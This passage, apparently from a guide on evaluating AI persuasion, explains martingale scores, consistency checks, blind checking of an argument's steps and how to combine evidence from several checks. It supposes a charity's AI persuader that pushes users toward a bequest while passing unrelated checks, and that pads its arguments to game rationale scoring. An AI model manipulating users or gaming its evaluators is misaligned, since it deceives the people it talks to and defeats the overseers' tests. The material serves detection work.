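| Statistical consistency | It fits the record of similar spending elsewhere |
| Projectability | Its assumptions also make predictions that someone can check |

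Cotenability is the least obvious of these. The economist Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the 19th century without railroads. One possible argument for this is that Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention which implies that cars could have arrived 50 years earlier should also imply that railroads would have been invented.

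Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, accepts most of the list but thinks parts are too strict. A far-fetched change can still reveal a cause, so minimal rewriting is a useful habit rather than a rule. Predictions are also an awkward test, because one may fail because of a faulty background assumption.

Tetlock and Belkin themselves noticed the problem that matters most for a tester, which is that each school of thought can produce its own favourite counterfactuals. A skilled persuader could probably build one case for the buses and another for the railway that both meet all six criteria. A tester can therefore use the criteria to expose a careless claim, but not to choose between two careful ones.

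### Whether beliefs fit together

A coherence check needs no answer key. It relies on the rule behind the earlier example of the report on the technology fund, that a rational person's present confidence equals the average of the levels she might reach later. If *E* is something she may learn, then

P(*A*) = P(*A* given *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*A* given not *E*) × P(not *E*).

The left side is her belief in *A* now, and the right side is the average of her two possible later beliefs. Suppose she is 50% confident of something and can predict that talking to an AI system will leave her at 60% whatever the truth is. Then she will learn nothing about the truth from the conversation, so she has no reason to end up at 60%. More generally, nobody should be able to use what she already knows to predict which way her beliefs will move.

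He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is its current value. They fitted the line

change in belief = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × starting belief + error

across many questions and took *β*₁ as the score. A positive score means that a reasoner tends to move further towards whatever it already favoured.

They tried it on six language models, using forecasts, opinions from the Reddit forum Change My View, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. A score of 0.103 means that if a model starts out 20 points more favourable to one claim than to another, each step of reasoning widens that gap by about two points on average. Telling the models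 to think critically hardly helped.

Higher scores went with lower accuracy on the forecasts, which is some reason to use the score where nobody can measure accuracy. He and colleagues didn't establish the same link for the conference decisions.

A tester who uses this method on people who have talked to a persuader should record beliefs so that higher numbers favour the persuader's sponsor, and should examine both *β*₀ and *β*₁. If the persuader moves everyone ten points towards its sponsor's side, wherever they began, *β*₁ is zero and the whole effect appears in *β*₀.

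Careless answers also distort the score. If a tenth of the variation in people's recorded starting beliefs is noise, regression to the mean will give a perfectly rational group a score of about −0.10, which is as large as the effect He and colleagues found for the Reddit opinions. People whose first answers were too timid will get a positive score as they learn, even though they are improving.

A shared shift on one question doesn't violate the rule. If a thousand people all become ten points more favourable to the bequest, they may have heard the same good new argument. The rule requires only that such shifts average out across questions. Suppose honest evidence typically moves a group's average by ten points, in either direction. A shift of at least that size towards the sponsor would happen on about one question in six. Over 100 unrelated questions, the average shift should be within a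 point or two of zero, so an average of even three points towards the sponsor would be suspicious.

The charity's system could still cheat by pushing only on the bequest, the one conclusion it aims to promote, and behaving perfectly on the other 99 questions. A ten-point push on that question would move the average by only a tenth of a point.

Other checks look for contradictions between answers given at the same time. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) found that GPT-4 made forecasts in which sporting records got worse over time, and that an older model was sometimes more willing to grant a suspect bail if he had committed more crimes. Someone who doesn't know the right answers can still see that at least one answer is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

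Here is how this might work for persuasion. After talking to an AI system, a man says there is an 80% chance that world population will be lower in 2200 than in 2100. He also puts the chance that birth rates stay low until 2150 at 50%. He thinks population will fall with probability 90% if they do and 40% if they don't. Those answers imply

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65,

not 0.80. If his answers agreed before the conversation, the system may have changed his conclusion without changing the beliefs that ought to support it. A more thorough persuader would have changed those too.

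The same approach can apply to historical counterfactuals. For *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) interviewed 15 experts, read the work of many more, and estimated the probabilities that different schools of thought would assign to various futures. They estimated that the school most worried about China would see a 39% chance of it lashing out militarily within ten years, and a 32% chance if the United States had pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defences. If an AI system convinced a member of this school that American policy on Taiwan's defences was the main cause of the danger, her new view would fit badly with her other beliefs. However, the study was a pilot, and the numbers are the researchers' estimates of what other people think.

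*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested how well ten such checks track accuracy. Those that tracked it best involved conditional probabilities. On one measure, violations of the simplest conditional rule correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions drawn from the news. For the rule about expected beliefs that the man broke, the correlations were 0.20 and −0.11. Part of the connection arises because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

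Consistency is also easy to fake. Someone who answers 50% to everything will pass several of the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, it did better on those checks but not reliably on others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. A developer who trained a persuader to leave people with consistent beliefs might achieve that without making the beliefs any more accurate.

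The rule about expected beliefs applies only to probabilities, so it is a poor fit for values. A rating of 70 out of 100 for "people in 2300 have as strong a claim on me as my neighbours" may express how strongly someone cares. Someone who takes up the cello in the hope of learning to love chamber music can rationally predict how her tastes will change. A moral realist could treat the rating as the probability that the claim is true, but the tester would have to be sure that participants meant it that way.

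Contradictions between value judgements are still worth pointing out because they give a person a reason to think again. But removing the contradictions can lead to opposite answers, as it did for the woman who compared populations.

### Checking an argument's parts

A persuader usually supports its conclusion with claims that someone else can check. In this procedure, the tester breaks the argument into steps and gives each to a checker who doesn't know the conclusion, hasn't read the persuader's prose and doesn't use the same AI system. Because the checkers don't know the conclusion, whether they would like it can't affect their work.

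Suppose the charity's system gave the woman this argument. The figures and findings are invented.

| Step | Kind of claim | What a checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| If $100,000 grows at 3% a year above inflation, it will be worth $1.9 million in a century | Arithmetic and a forecast | The sum is right, but the charity's 1% annual charge would reduce the result to about $720,000 |
| The charity never spends bequests early | Fact | Its accounts show that it spent two of the last nine early |
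| A person's well-being matters equally whenever she lives | Value | Nothing that would settle it |
| So the money will do more good in a century than now | Inference | This doesn't follow unless the money grows faster than the cost of helping someone |
| So she should leave it to the charity | Inference and value | This assumes that she has no stronger duty to her family |

The checkers have found a misleading figure, a false statement and a gap in the reasoning without deciding what anyone owes to the future. The woman might repair the argument by choosing a cheaper fund and finding evidence of what it costs to help people. She might also realise that the large number had impressed her more than the moral principle did.

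The value premise remains unchecked, which limits what the other checks can achieve. Suppose she is 50% confident that well-being matters equally at all times, and 60% confident that everything else in the argument holds. If the two are independent, the argument has a 30% chance of being sound. If a repaired version passed every factual check, the 60% might rise to 95%, which would give the argument about a 48% chance of being sound. Fact-checking alone could not raise that above 50%. Even if the argument is unsound, her conclusion might be right for some other reason.

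Even if each step is true, the argument could leave out that the charity's earlier projects had failed. The tester should also ask checkers to list important facts missing from the argument, which takes more judgement than verifying the ones it contains.

She might hope to save time by scoring the general quality of the reasoning. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) reports a software analysis of the explanations people gave for geopolitical forecasts. More accurate forecasters tended to compare the case with similar past events and to weigh opposing considerations. For example, when asked whether North Korea would launch a missile, one person speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted when the last launch was.

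So the way people reason can be evidence of whether they are right, before anyone knows the outcome. But those forecasters were trying to be accurate. A persuader that knew about the scoring could argue for any conclusion and raise its score by adding a base rate and a few sentences beginning with "however".

### Combining the checks

If two checks make independent errors, a tester can multiply their likelihood ratios. For example, if 70% of correct views and 50% of incorrect views pass each check, passing both multiplies the odds that a view is correct by 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96, which raises a 50% probability to 66%.

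Often the errors won't be independent. A false statistic in a respected report could get past a fact-checker and also survive a rebuttal, because the critic had read the same report. What the tester needs is the ratio for the second check among views that have already passed the first:

combined ratio = P(pass 1 if right) / P(pass 1 if wrong) × P(pass 2 if right and passed 1) / P(pass 2 if wrong and passed 1).

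| How the checks are related | Correct views that pass both | Incorrect views that pass both | Combined ratio | Confidence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 49% | 25% | 1.96 | 66% |
| Partly shared errors | 59.5% | 37.5% | 1.59 | 61% |
| Identical results | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 58% |

In the last row, the second check adds nothing because it always agrees with the first. Counting it as further evidence is a mistake that grows quickly as a tester adds checks. If she multiplied the ratios of ten checks like these, she would be 97% confident, but if all ten always agreed, she should be only 58% confident.

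Measuring the combination directly is safer. The tester can run every check, including order tests and comparisons with unexposed reviewers, on the questions with known answers, and find what share of right conclusions and what share of wrong ones pass them all. If 45% of the right ones and 15% of the wrong ones pass, the ratio is 3, which already accounts for any errors the checks share. She should then move from even odds to 75% when a conclusion passes every check. Few wrong conclusions will pass them all, so she will need many questions to estimate the 15% accurately. She also has to assume that the ratio holds for the question she can't settle.
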